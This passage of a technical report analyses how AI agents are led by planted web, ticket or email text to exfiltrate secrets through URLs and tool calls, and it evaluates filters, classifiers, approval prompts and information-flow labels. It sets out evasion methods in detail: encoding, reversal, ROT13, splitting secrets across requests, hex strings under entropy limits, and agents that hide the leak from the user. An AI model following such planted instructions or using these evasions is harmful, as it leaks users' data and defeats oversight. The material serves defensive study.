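A filter's effectiveness also depends on which text it checks. Microsoft has a preview feature that stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains, for example, a passport number. It checks only what the user types, not uploaded files. If planted text made Copilot search for a passport number it had found in an email, the feature would miss it because the user hadn't typed the number.

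An entropy filter looks for randomness. Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how evenly a string uses its characters, in bits per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string that repeats one character scores 0, and a string of n different characters scores log₂(n). Random keys usually score higher than words of the same length, so the filter blocks any string above a threshold. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay researchers, set the threshold at 4.0 bits and checked URL values longer than ten characters.

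The paper's sample key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has 20 characters. "E" and the underscore appear three times each, and 14 other characters appear once. The entropy is therefore 14 × (1/20) × log₂(20) + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3), which is 3.03 + 0.82, or 3.85 bits. That is below the threshold, so the entropy filter would let the key through. The table shows the results of applying the study's keyword and entropy filters to this key and some other strings.

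| Value in the URL | Entropy (bits per character) | Keyword filter | Entropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample key | 3.85 | Blocks | Allows |
| The sample key, reversed | 3.85 | Allows | Allows |
| The sample key in Base64 | 4.09 | Allows | Blocks |
| Any key in hexadecimal | At most 4.00 | Allows | Allows |
| "cheap flights from boston to munich 12 march" | 4.05 | Allows | Blocks |

Hexadecimal uses only 16 symbols, so the Shannon entropy of a hexadecimal string can't exceed log₂(16) = 4 bits per character, however long the string is. A filter that blocks only requests with entropy above a threshold of 4 or more would therefore allow a 256-bit key written in hexadecimal, even though it could block a search for flights. A lower threshold would catch more keys, but it would also block more ordinary searches.

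False alarms are a problem for text-matching filters. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) ran several detectors on 1,000 harmless prompts in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. Searching the model's output for credentials flagged 8% of the prompts, and LlamaGuard, a model trained to spot unsafe text, flagged 18%. If the 8% rate also held for web requests, an agent making 25 harmless fetches would set off two false alarms on average.

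A filter can also count requests instead of inspecting their text. Thirty fetches from one unfamiliar site within a minute would stand out in most sessions. This works without recognizing the secret, but it won't catch an agent that puts the whole secret in one URL.

### The Silent Egress study

Lan and colleagues built an agent that automatically previews any web page the user mentions and adds the page's text to the model's context. They ran the model, a small open one called qwen2.5:7b, on their own equipment. The user always asked for a summary of a page. Text planted in the page, worded as a routine check, instructed the agent to send a key from its context to a server the researchers controlled.

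The researchers put the planted text in four places: the page's title, its metadata description, its body and the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. The instructions were to send the key either in one request or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those runs, the answer shown to the user was harmless and gave no sign of the leak. Checking only the answers would have missed about 400 successful attacks. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have caused the requests.

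Redirects made almost no difference (88.8%, against 87.5% for direct visits). When the agent sent the key in one request, the position of the text mattered little, and success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%.

These conditions were easy for the attacker. The key was already in the context, so the agent didn't have to find it, and the agent's standing instructions explained little beyond how to call tools. But the attacks were simple, and the researchers didn't adapt them to the defenses. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because a real attacker would write better text, but they acknowledge that the setup favored the attacker. These two effects work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, so the 88.1% is best read as a result for this agent.

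### The defense test

The researchers then ran each defense 30 times on one combination, with the planted text in the body, a direct visit and a single request.

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiter tags | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
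| Domain list | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The hardened prompt told the model never to follow instructions from web content. The delimiter tags, which marked web content as untrusted data, changed nothing on their own. Adding them to the hardened prompt seemed to help a little, but the difference was only three runs out of 30, which could easily be chance.

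The domain list stopped all 30 attempts, but the setup guaranteed this because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. In practice, attackers have several ways around such lists. Still, the result shows that a check outside the model can work even when the model obeys the planted text every time.

The study's "redirect detection" rule blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings such as .xyz, and URL paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". The name is misleading, and the test involved no redirects. The paper's sample attack uses a path called "collect", which a real attacker could rename.

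The attempt rates for the two content filters are harder to explain. A filter checks a request after the model has written it, so in an attack that needs only one request, it can't affect whether the model tries. The agent tried in all 30 runs without a defense and in all 30 with the domain list. It should have tried about as often with the content filters, but it tried in only seven runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter.

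Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids writing random-looking values when software monitors for them. But they don't mention the filter sending the model any message, and a model with frozen weights doesn't learn from one run to the next, so it had no way to know about the filter. Chance also can't explain the fall from 30 runs to none.

A counting error is more plausible. By "tried", the researchers may have meant that the filter flagged a request, which would fit their remark that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the key, so the keyword filter reacted in only 23.3% of runs. But then the other 23 requests should have reached the attacker, and the study reports that none did. The researchers may also have changed something else between conditions, such as the prompt.

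The entropy filter's 0% isn't evidence that it works, because it had no requests to block. If the test used the sample key in plain text, the filter would have let it through. The keyword filter's result depends on a test key that contains the words "secret" and "API key", which real keys rarely do.

### Results for other models

Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. A few months earlier, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) had tested 28 models on a harder version of the task in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*. Their agent had access to a company knowledge base and a web-search tool that could also open pages. The planted text told the agent to look up a secret in the knowledge base, put it in a URL and open that URL with the web-search tool. Each model faced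 1,068 variants of the attack once.

Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and five other models never did. The study found no clear link between a model's size and its vulnerability. Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger relative of the model in *Silent Egress*, leaked in 5.2% of attempts. The two studies used different attacks, so the difference in leak rates doesn't prove that the larger model is safer, but it doesn't support the idea that more capable models leak more.

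The wording of the attack probably matters more. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested qwen2.5:7b itself in an agent instructed to protect the secret. Ten kinds of plainly worded attack succeeded 10% of the time. Presenting the same leak as a routine technical requirement, such as a checksum or a required field, raised the rate to 62.5%. The same change raised GPT-4o's rate from 0% to 40%. The attack text in *Silent Egress* also described the leak as a required check, which may be one reason its rates were so high.

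Rahman and Kim also tried three of the reworded attacks and a new one on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 valid trials succeeded. They couldn't tell which part of the product stopped the attacks, and they tested only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, not whether it left through a tool.

Two broader tests included newer models, but neither measured data theft through reads separately. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer, which is the kind of concealment Lan and colleagues measured. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6% across 19 models, with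 GPT-5 at 26.3% and the later GPT-5.4 at 12.6%.

The 720 failed attempts by Trajectory Labs suggest that the latest models from the leading companies resist planted text far better than qwen2.5:7b did. The figures in *Silent Egress* are more relevant to people who run small open models on their own machines.

Resistance to planted text also doesn't help if the model itself has been trained to leak data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack that trains a hidden backdoor into a model. When triggered, the model reads the user's information from session memory and sends it out disguised as ordinary retrieval requests. A filter on outgoing requests might still catch this.

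### Encoded secrets

ShadowLeak got an employee's details past OpenAI's safeguards by encoding them in Base64, and encoding can get data past filters too. Rahman and Kim gave their filter the exact secret to look for, which few real filters have. It blocked any request containing the secret unless the request was going to a trusted host. They then told GPT-4o to disguise the secret in various ways.

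The filter reduced leaks only slightly, from 56.7% of trials to 50.0% across six versions of the attack. The reversed secret got through every time. After the researchers made the filter undo reversal, Base64, hexadecimal and added separators before looking for the secret, none of the six versions succeeded. But when they switched to ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, the secret got out in all 20 trials.

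Reversal and ROT13 also leave a string's entropy unchanged, because they only reorder the characters or replace each letter with another. An entropy filter that allows a key in plain text will therefore allow it reversed or encoded in ROT13.

Their agent sent the data with a write tool that posts content, but a filter inspects the arguments of a web fetch in the same way.

Decoy credentials avoid some of the false alarms. Chauhan and Revankar place fake credentials in the agent's context alongside the real ones. The fakes have no legitimate use, so a request that contains one is almost certainly a leak. If there are m real credentials and k decoys, and a thief who can't tell them apart picks one at random, the chance of picking a decoy is k/(m + k). With one real key and three decoys, that is 75%. The thief can avoid the decoys if the context reveals which key a working tool uses, and a text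 search will miss encoded decoys as well as encoded keys.

### Secrets split across requests

An attacker can also tell the agent to send a secret in pieces. Lan and colleagues give the example of four-character fragments, numbered so that the attacker's server can reassemble them. A filter that checks each request separately will miss the word "secret" if one request contains "SECR" and the next contains "ET_A". Lan and colleagues' entropy filter ignores values this short, and four characters can't score more than two bits of entropy anyway.

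Splitting the key across requests made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 99.2% of runs when it sent the key in one request, and in 77.1% when it had to split it. The largest drop, from 96.7% to 60.0%, was for text in the metadata description on direct visits. The researchers suggest that longer instructions compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra request is another chance to make a mistake. If four requests each had an independent 90% chance of success, all four would succeed only 66% of the time.

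Lan and colleagues define a completion rate to measure how often the attacker received the whole key, but they give no figure for it. In their worked example, the four fragments of four characters each contain only 16 of the sample key's 20 characters.

The study's figures for its main measure of leakage, Leak@k, are also unreliable. Leak@k is the share of runs in which any sensitive data, even a fragment, appears in the first k requests. Leak@3 can therefore never be lower than Leak@1, but for split secrets the study reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. The Leak@1 figure matches the average of the results for the separate combinations, so the error is probably in Leak@3.

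Leak@1 looks too low as well. The agent contacted the server in 77.1% of the split runs, and Leak@1 should be close to that if the first request usually carried a fragment. Either the agent often sent something else first, or the scoring software failed to recognize short fragments. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting cuts Leak@1 by 73%, but most of that drop may come from the software missing fragments.

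The loss of reliability may also be specific to small models, since Claude made a much longer sequence of requests in the Memory Heist.

Data can still leak when a language model replaces the pattern filter. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that checks the meaning of what an agent sends. An attacker could still split one protected fact across several writes that each look harmless. The checker's main failure was missing paraphrased secrets, and it sometimes blocked harmless messages that only named a protected record.

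### Patterns across requests

Catching a secret split across several requests requires software that remembers earlier ones. In the Memory Heist, Claude opened a series of addresses on the same site, each one character longer than the last. dyb points out that a simple detector could have noticed this before Claude finished spelling the user's name. Ordinary browsing can look similar, for example when an agent pages through documentation, so dyb suggests raising an alarm only when the paths get longer, each adds a single character from a limited alphabet, and the requests come faster than is normal for the conversation. In July 2026, dyb could find no agent platform that ran such a check.

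This detector is tailored to one attack. It would have missed ZombieAgent, whose ready-made addresses didn't need to grow.

Adding up everything the agent sends is harder to evade than searching requests for secrets. The system for running agents described in *L3M* (2026) counts every byte of each outgoing request against every kind of private data the agent holds, since any byte could hide part of a secret. The agent can't have leaked more of one kind of data than it has read, or more than it has sent. If it has read a 2,000-byte payroll record and sent 500 bytes in URLs, at most 500 bytes of the record can have leaked through those URLs. This limit holds however the record is encoded, but the software must track what the agent has read.

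Like a cap on requests, a limit on outgoing data has to be high enough for legitimate work. An agent that opens 40 pages with 100-character addresses sends 4,000 bytes, enough to carry more than a hundred 256-bit keys. A limit high enough for research would prevent the theft of a large database but not of a password.

Chauhan and Revankar try to count only the bits that reveal something about a secret. Their software estimates how much each reply discloses, adds up the estimates over the conversation and intervenes when the total nears a limit. In 50 invented conversations, it caught slow leaks that checks on single replies missed. The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the leak, and they excluded credentials sent in tool arguments, so they haven't shown that the method works for web fetches.

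Several requests can also reveal a secret together, even when no attacker has planted anything. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks that mixed a fictional company's private documents with web searches. A second model played an observer, such as a search provider, who saw only the search queries. In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocery company's online traffic growth in 2020. Its next search, on another subject, includes the figure 15%. The observer can infer that the company's traffic grew by 15%, though no single query reveals this.

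Across six open models, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 9.7% to 42.9% of tasks. This is close to a worst case, because the observer saw every query in order. A prompt that warned the agent about leaks cut the rate for Gemma 4 31B from 9.7% to 1.9% but did not change the rate for StepFun 3.5 Flash.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for queries that leaked information, including those that did so only in combination. Its leak rate fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and its task completion rate rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Adding a filter that removed every name from the queries cut the leak rate to 1.1% but lowered task completion to 52.6%.

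## Read-only labels, approval prompts and the difference from writes

Many permission systems inspect an outgoing request only if it is a write, because somebody can usually judge whether the user wants the change and whether they could undo it if it was wrong.

### The question that suits a write

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, built an approval process around this question for agents that work with business software. When an agent requests a change, the server by default saves it as a draft for a person to review. For a risky change, the agent may first have to request a preflight, in which the server works out what the change would do and returns a short code computed from the tool's name, the arguments and the expected effect. The server later refuses the change unless the code still matches, so an agent can't get approval for one payment and then send another.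 An optional second code captures the state of the affected record. If somebody edits the record while the draft is waiting, the server refuses the change and the agent has to ask again.

All of this applies only to changes, since a read would produce an empty draft. OpenPort typically rates read-only tools as low risk, though it still restricts them. An agent can read only the records that an administrator has granted, the server limits how often it can make requests, and bulk exports count as high risk. But these rules control which records the agent can get. They don't stop it from later putting one of those records in a web address.

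Many reads would fail a literal test of whether an action can be undone. A deleted file can often be restored from a backup, but disclosing a customer list to an attacker cannot be undone. Reads pass the test because permission systems apply it to the system that the tool addresses, which a read leaves unchanged.

### Four hints from the tool's author

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author describe the tool's behavior with four true-or-false labels, called hints. The client, which is the program that runs the agent, can use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. The table gives each hint's meaning, the value a client should assume if the author omits it and, in the last column, uses suggested in a post on the protocol's blog.

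| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not just add | True | Warn the user first if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside parties | True | Check the result for untrusted content if true |

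A client that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data and contact outside parties. Many servers don't label their tools, though, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Clients most often use the hints to decide when to show an approval prompt. If a trusted server labels a tool read-only, the client may run it without asking. A web search tool would normally have both readOnlyHint and openWorldHint set to true. The first lets the client skip the prompt, and the suggested response to the second is to check the results. Neither hint makes the client check the search terms before sending them.

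*Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for C# programmers, defines the read-only hint as meaning that a tool doesn't create, update or delete data "in any system". A web fetch usually adds a line to the site's log, so it probably wouldn't qualify under this wording. HTTP counts only the changes that the client asks for, and most toolmakers probably have that looser sense in mind.

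### When the label is wrong

A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol standard, therefore requires clients to distrust these labels unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The protocol's designers decided to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

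Most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it. They may then run a stranger's tool without a confirmation prompt because the stranger labelled it read-only.

A label can also be wrong when its author is honest. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, by researchers at the security company Trend Micro, examines a tool server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The server, built from Anthropic's source code, was presented as letting a model inspect the database but never change it. People had downloaded the packaged version more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a site for sharing software.

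The server enforced read-only access by running each query inside a read-only transaction, a mode in which PostgreSQL rejects changes. But it passed the model's text to the database as a single message, which PostgreSQL allows to contain several commands. A query could therefore close the read-only transaction and run further commands in an ordinary one. When the researchers asked a coding agent to look for weaknesses, it first reported that the server allowed only reads. It found the flaw after they asked whether it was sure.

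The researchers then built a support agent that used this server to read customers' tickets. The same database held login tokens and API keys that were hidden from customers, and a comments table that customers could read. One ticket contained planted instructions written to resemble an internal procedure. The agent read the secrets with one call and used a second to copy them into the comments table, where the customer who wrote the ticket could read them.

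Anthropic deprecated its original server in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog disclosed the flaw that August. The Docker version stayed available until early 2026. TrendAI reported it on 28 January, and Docker confirmed the report two days later and has since removed the package.

With a read-only account, the database would have rejected the second call, whatever text the model sent. The restriction belongs in the database, which can enforce it, while a label only describes what the tool's author intended. The agent could still have read every secret in the table. A server that allowed only reads would have blocked this way of sending the secrets out, but a web fetch would have provided another.

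For Google's BigQuery database server, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists one tool that can run any query and another for read-only queries, with an instruction for the model to use the second if possible. That instruction is only advice, but an administrator who wants to prevent changes can withhold the general tool.

Shell commands are harder to label because the same command can do different things in different folders. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the design decisions in a harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls. Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom and tested ten others by hand. Checking a project's status in a version-control program looks like a read, but the project's settings can name a program to run on every status check. A stranger's project can therefore start its own code through a "read-only" command. Joshi's rule is that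 a harness should run a command without asking the user only if it interprets every character exactly as the shell will. The catalogue records that Crewroom doesn't yet meet this rule. A list of safe command names offers even less protection. Claude Code's early list included lookups that leaked data through host names.

### What an accurate label leaves out

Even when a read-only label is accurate, the client can't learn from it who receives the tool's arguments. The closest of the four hints is openWorldHint, but it uses one value for two risks, since a tool can bring in text from strangers, send data to them, or do both. A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses a separate egressHint for tools that can send data outside the system. The post's examples are sending email, uploading files and publishing content, which are all writes. The hint would help with reads only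 if toolmakers also set it on web fetches and lookups.

A label on one tool also cannot describe the rest of the session, because users often combine tools from several servers and no one toolmaker knows which other tools will be present.

The protocol's blog lists five open proposals for new labels. Three would each add one hint (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint or trustedHint). GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote another, for trust and sensitivity labels, after running into gaps in their own products. It would let a server label the data in each result as well as the tool, which matters because a mailbox search may return a newsletter or a payroll file. Under the proposal, a session's sensitivity could rise as the agent read more but never fall, so a client could apply a rule to the whole session.

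These labels would still come from the server, and a dishonest server could mislabel its results as easily as its tools. Adoption is also slow. A Model Context Protocol working group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is discussing the proposals, but under its charter it can only make recommendations. The official list of changes in the protocol's July 2026 revision includes nothing about tool hints.

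An organization that runs agents can already keep its own record of which tools do what. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) argues that the protocol standardizes messages but not trust, since a client reads whatever list of tools a server declares. Metere developed an extension to let one agent use Google's mail, calendar and file servers safely. It starts from three things the client cannot know: which servers it may use, how sensitive the data may be, and which of a server's tools are allowed.

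### How coding agents treat reads

Claude Code's auto mode handles local and external reads differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scan of tool results as a defense for what the agent reads, and a classifier, a separate model that reviews tool calls, as a defense for what it does. When the scan finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the context but still passes the result on.

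File reads, text searches and code navigation skip the classifier because, according to Anthropic, these tools can't change anything. A web fetch doesn't change anything in that sense either, but it goes to the classifier, as do shell commands and calls to outside tools. The design therefore separates calls that stay on the user's computer from calls that leave it, which is better for preventing leaks than separating reads from writes.

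The classifier doesn't block every fetch that carries private data. Anthropic's current documentation lists read-only web requests among the actions the classifier allows by default, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses among those it blocks. A fetch with a stolen key in its URL fits both descriptions, so blocking it depends on the classifier detecting the key. When Claude Code runs the check itself, it removes tool results from the classifier's input so that planted text can't influence the verdict. It also leaves out the agent's file reads and searches. The classifier might therefore receive a URL that ends in a strange string, but no record that the agent had just opened a file of passwords.

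Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, including credentials in URLs and many disguised requests. The classifier missed 5.7% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. In a later pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the agent's surroundings. The miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points. These figures don't show how the classifier would handle a secret sent through the agent's choice of ready-made links.

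Claude Code does prompt the user about one kind of local read. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read outside the project folder in auto mode, the user can allow such reads from then on, block them in every later session, or decide just this once. This limits which private data can enter the context, and it requires one decision from the user instead of hundreds. Background sessions run these reads without prompting, so anyone who leaves agents unattended should turn the block on beforehand.

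A file read can also be an external read, because a path can point to a folder on another machine. Whoever runs that machine then learns which file the agent requested. Claude Code asks the user before any read from a network path, even if the user has written a rule that allows it.

Other harnesses also start reads before the model has finished its reply. Crewroom does this, and Joshi describes it as common because waiting adds seconds to every read. If the connection drops or the harness discards the reply, it may run the same reads again, which wastes a little time for a local file. If a harness started web fetches early too, discarding the reply couldn't undo a request that had already reached the site. Joshi lists a related bug in which the harness reports to the model that a read never ran when it did.

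Some products let users disable writes. GitHub's tools have a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. It prevents the pull-request attack that Willison lists, but another tool in the same session could still send private code out.

### How carefully people review prompts

The Model Context Protocol says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises clients to show the user a call's arguments before sending them, to avoid data theft. The user needs to see those arguments to judge an external read, but if a client skips the prompt for every tool labelled read-only, the user has no chance to refuse the call.

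Asking users to approve every read would not work well either. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse things they had read.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

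Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers also had nothing to lose from a mistake because they weren't working on their own projects, and developers may take more care with their own files. But the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, and a URL containing an employee's name or a string of Base64 would probably be harder to notice. An agent researching a report may open dozens of pages, so if each one needed approval, the user would soon reach the stage where the testers caught one dangerous command in twenty.

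Some leaks get past even a user who reads every approval prompt. A person approving ZombieAgent's fixed addresses one at a time would have seen nothing private in any of them.

Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Joshi describes one case in which harmless prompts pushed someone toward the most permissive mode.

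For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access and set stricter limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. They best understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure how agents used their data. Stealing a record changes no files, so it falls in the area they understood less well.

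Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A harness that turns ten quick approvals of web fetches into a standing permission could be basing that permission on the user's tiredness. They also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less of the agents' overreach than those who decided on each action, and participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that happened. Writing rules in advance doesn't help if the user can't foresee what the agent will ask for.

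Better approval prompts may help a little. Joshi recommends putting the harness's own warning above the model's description, because a model can describe a dangerous command in calm terms. The prompt should also show hidden characters as visible codes. For an external read, a similar prompt could show who will receive the request and which private sources the agent has opened. Nobody has yet measured how many leaks people would catch with such a prompt.

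### Shavit's experiment

If people can review only a few requests well, a permission system should save their attention for the calls that can do harm. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026), who works at the security company Silverfort, measured what happens when a system stops checking some reads. Shavit used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email, travel bookings and banking while exposed to text planted to redirect them.

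In Shavit's audit, a model writes a plan before the agent has read anything. From the user's request and the list of available tools, it sets out which tools the task needs, what limits apply to their arguments and which steps must come first. Ordinary software then checks every call against the plan. In one example, the user asks who is coming to a networking event, and the event's description contains planted text instructing the agent to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email.

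This kind of check also blocks legitimate work, because the plan often omits a tool the agent turns out to need. Shavit therefore sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand into 44 local reads, 24 writes or other outward actions, and one external read, a tool for fetching web pages. Shavit then ran the audit with different groups of reads exempt. The results cover 76 tasks that were not used in the design.

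| Calls exempt from the audit | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (no audit) | 45.7% | None |
| None | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Local reads | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Local reads and web fetches | 5.8% | 17.5% |

Exempting the 44 local reads saved a good deal of work, apparently without letting more attacks succeed. Also exempting the web fetch tool nearly tripled the number of successful attacks. The arrangement that lost the least work exempted local reads and dropped the rules about the order of steps. It blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

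The unchanged 2.0% is weaker evidence than it looks. Shavit counted an attack as stopped if the audit caught its first malicious call that was not a local read, so exempting local reads could hardly change the figure. When Shavit counted the first malicious call of any kind, the exemption raised the success rate from 3.3% to 11.4%. The increase came mostly from attacks that began with a local read, such as an email search, and the audit would still have caught their later steps. That is a reasonable argument for the stricter measure of harm, but Shavit adopted that measure only after seeing how the exemption affected the original one.

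The web fetch result is more informative because the measure did count those calls. It comes from a single tool, but it fits how the disclosed attacks worked.

Shavit replayed logs of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, rather than running the agent with the audit switched on, and assumed that the agent would give up when the audit blocked a call. A real agent might find another route, so attacks could succeed more often than reported. It might also find another way to finish a harmless task, so the audit might interfere less than the table suggests. The experiment included no attackers who adapted to the audit, and the audit would have missed an attack that leaked data through reads misclassified as local.

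Shavit also ran a live test with GPT-5.2, a newer model, without any defense. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never obeyed it. The audit had nothing to prevent, so Shavit didn't test it live. An attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. The percentages in the table describe protection for an older, more easily misled agent and can't predict how much protection the audit would add for a current one.

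A simpler defense in AgentDojo, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, also did well on the same tasks. This filter let 6.5% of attacks through and didn't reduce the agent's useful work. Those runs were live, unlike Shavit's replays, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. If a task needs no web access, either method would leave the agent without a web fetch to misuse.

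### Four questions for each tool

Shavit's category of local reads includes both a file that the user wrote and an inbox of messages from strangers. Grouping them worked in an experiment that still checked every later write and web fetch. A system needs to distinguish the two reads to determine why a later call is dangerous. The table below lists four questions about each tool, and readOnlyHint covers only the first. Editing a file in the user's project changes something but can be safer than fetching a web page, since no outsider sees the edit and the user can reverse it.

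| Tool | Changes state? | Reads private data? | Returns content outsiders can write? | Shows its arguments to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file the user wrote | No | Yes | No | No |
| Search the user's inbox | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query a company's support tickets | No, if the database account can only read | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search the web | No | No | Yes | Yes, to the search provider |
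| Fetch a web page | No, apart from a log entry | Not usually | Yes | Yes, to the site's operator |
| Convert currency with a stranger's tool | The user can't tell | Only what the agent puts in the call | Yes | Yes, to the tool's operator |
| Edit a file in the user's project | Yes | No | No | No, unless the folder is shared |
| Send an email | Yes | No | No | Yes, to the recipients |

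## Rules that depend on what the session has already read

The four questions describe a tool, but a tool's safety can also depend on what the session has already read. For example, an agent can leak its user's mail by fetching an airline's web page only if it has already read the mail. A permission system can account for this by keeping a record of what the session has taken in, known as session taint. In the simplest version, software sets one mark when private data enters the context and another when text that an outsider could have written enters it.

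### Two labels and three steps

More precise systems use labels instead of marks. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's context two labels. R is the set of people and companies who may read everything in the context, and t is how far the context can be trusted. If an outsider could have written any part of the context, all of it counts as untrusted. Software can build a rule for tool calls from these labels in three steps.

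| Step | When | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Observer check | Before every call | Allows the call only if every observer is in R |
| Merge | After every result | Replaces R with R ∩ R′, and t with the less trusted of t and t′, where R′ and t′ are the result's labels |
| Steering check | Before every write | Allows the write if t is trusted, and otherwise asks the user |

The merge keeps only the readers that both labels allow. If users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read text that draws on both, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A public web page leaves R unchanged, because anyone may read it, but makes the context untrusted. A file that the user wrote can narrow R but doesn't make the context untrusted.

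A local read always passes the observer check because no outsider can see it, so an agent can open the user's files at any time without asking. A web fetch passes only while the site's operator and anyone else who can see the call are in R.

These ideas date to 1973, when D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula of the research organization MITRE published a model for computers that hold secrets. Their best-known rule, often called "no write down", forbids a program that has read secret data from writing to a less secret place. The model still allows the program to read less secret documents. A web fetch looks like such a read, but it also writes the URL into the site's log, so a fetch made after the agent has read something private is a write down.

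Kenneth Biba reversed the rule in 1977 to protect data from tampering, so that untrusted data can't influence an action that requires trusted data. An agent that pays an invoice on instructions from a stranger's email breaks Biba's rule. Dorothy Denning had published the general theory in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both, so software can always determine the label for a mixture of data.

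Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the two conditions in one formula. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d if and only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s).

C is how private something is, I is how trustworthy it is, and ⊑ means "is no higher than". The destination must be cleared for data as private as the source, and the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

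### One task in two orders

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize today's mail and look up a named airline's baggage allowance. The request contains nothing private, so the context starts out trusted and readable by anyone. Costa and colleagues label user requests this way by default, but a request that contains private information should carry a private label.

| Order | Call | R before the call | Observers | Decision | Labels afterward |
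|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail first | Read the mail | Anyone | Mail provider | Allowed | User and mail provider; untrusted |
| Mail first | Fetch the airline's page | User and mail provider | The site's operator and others | Stopped | Unchanged |
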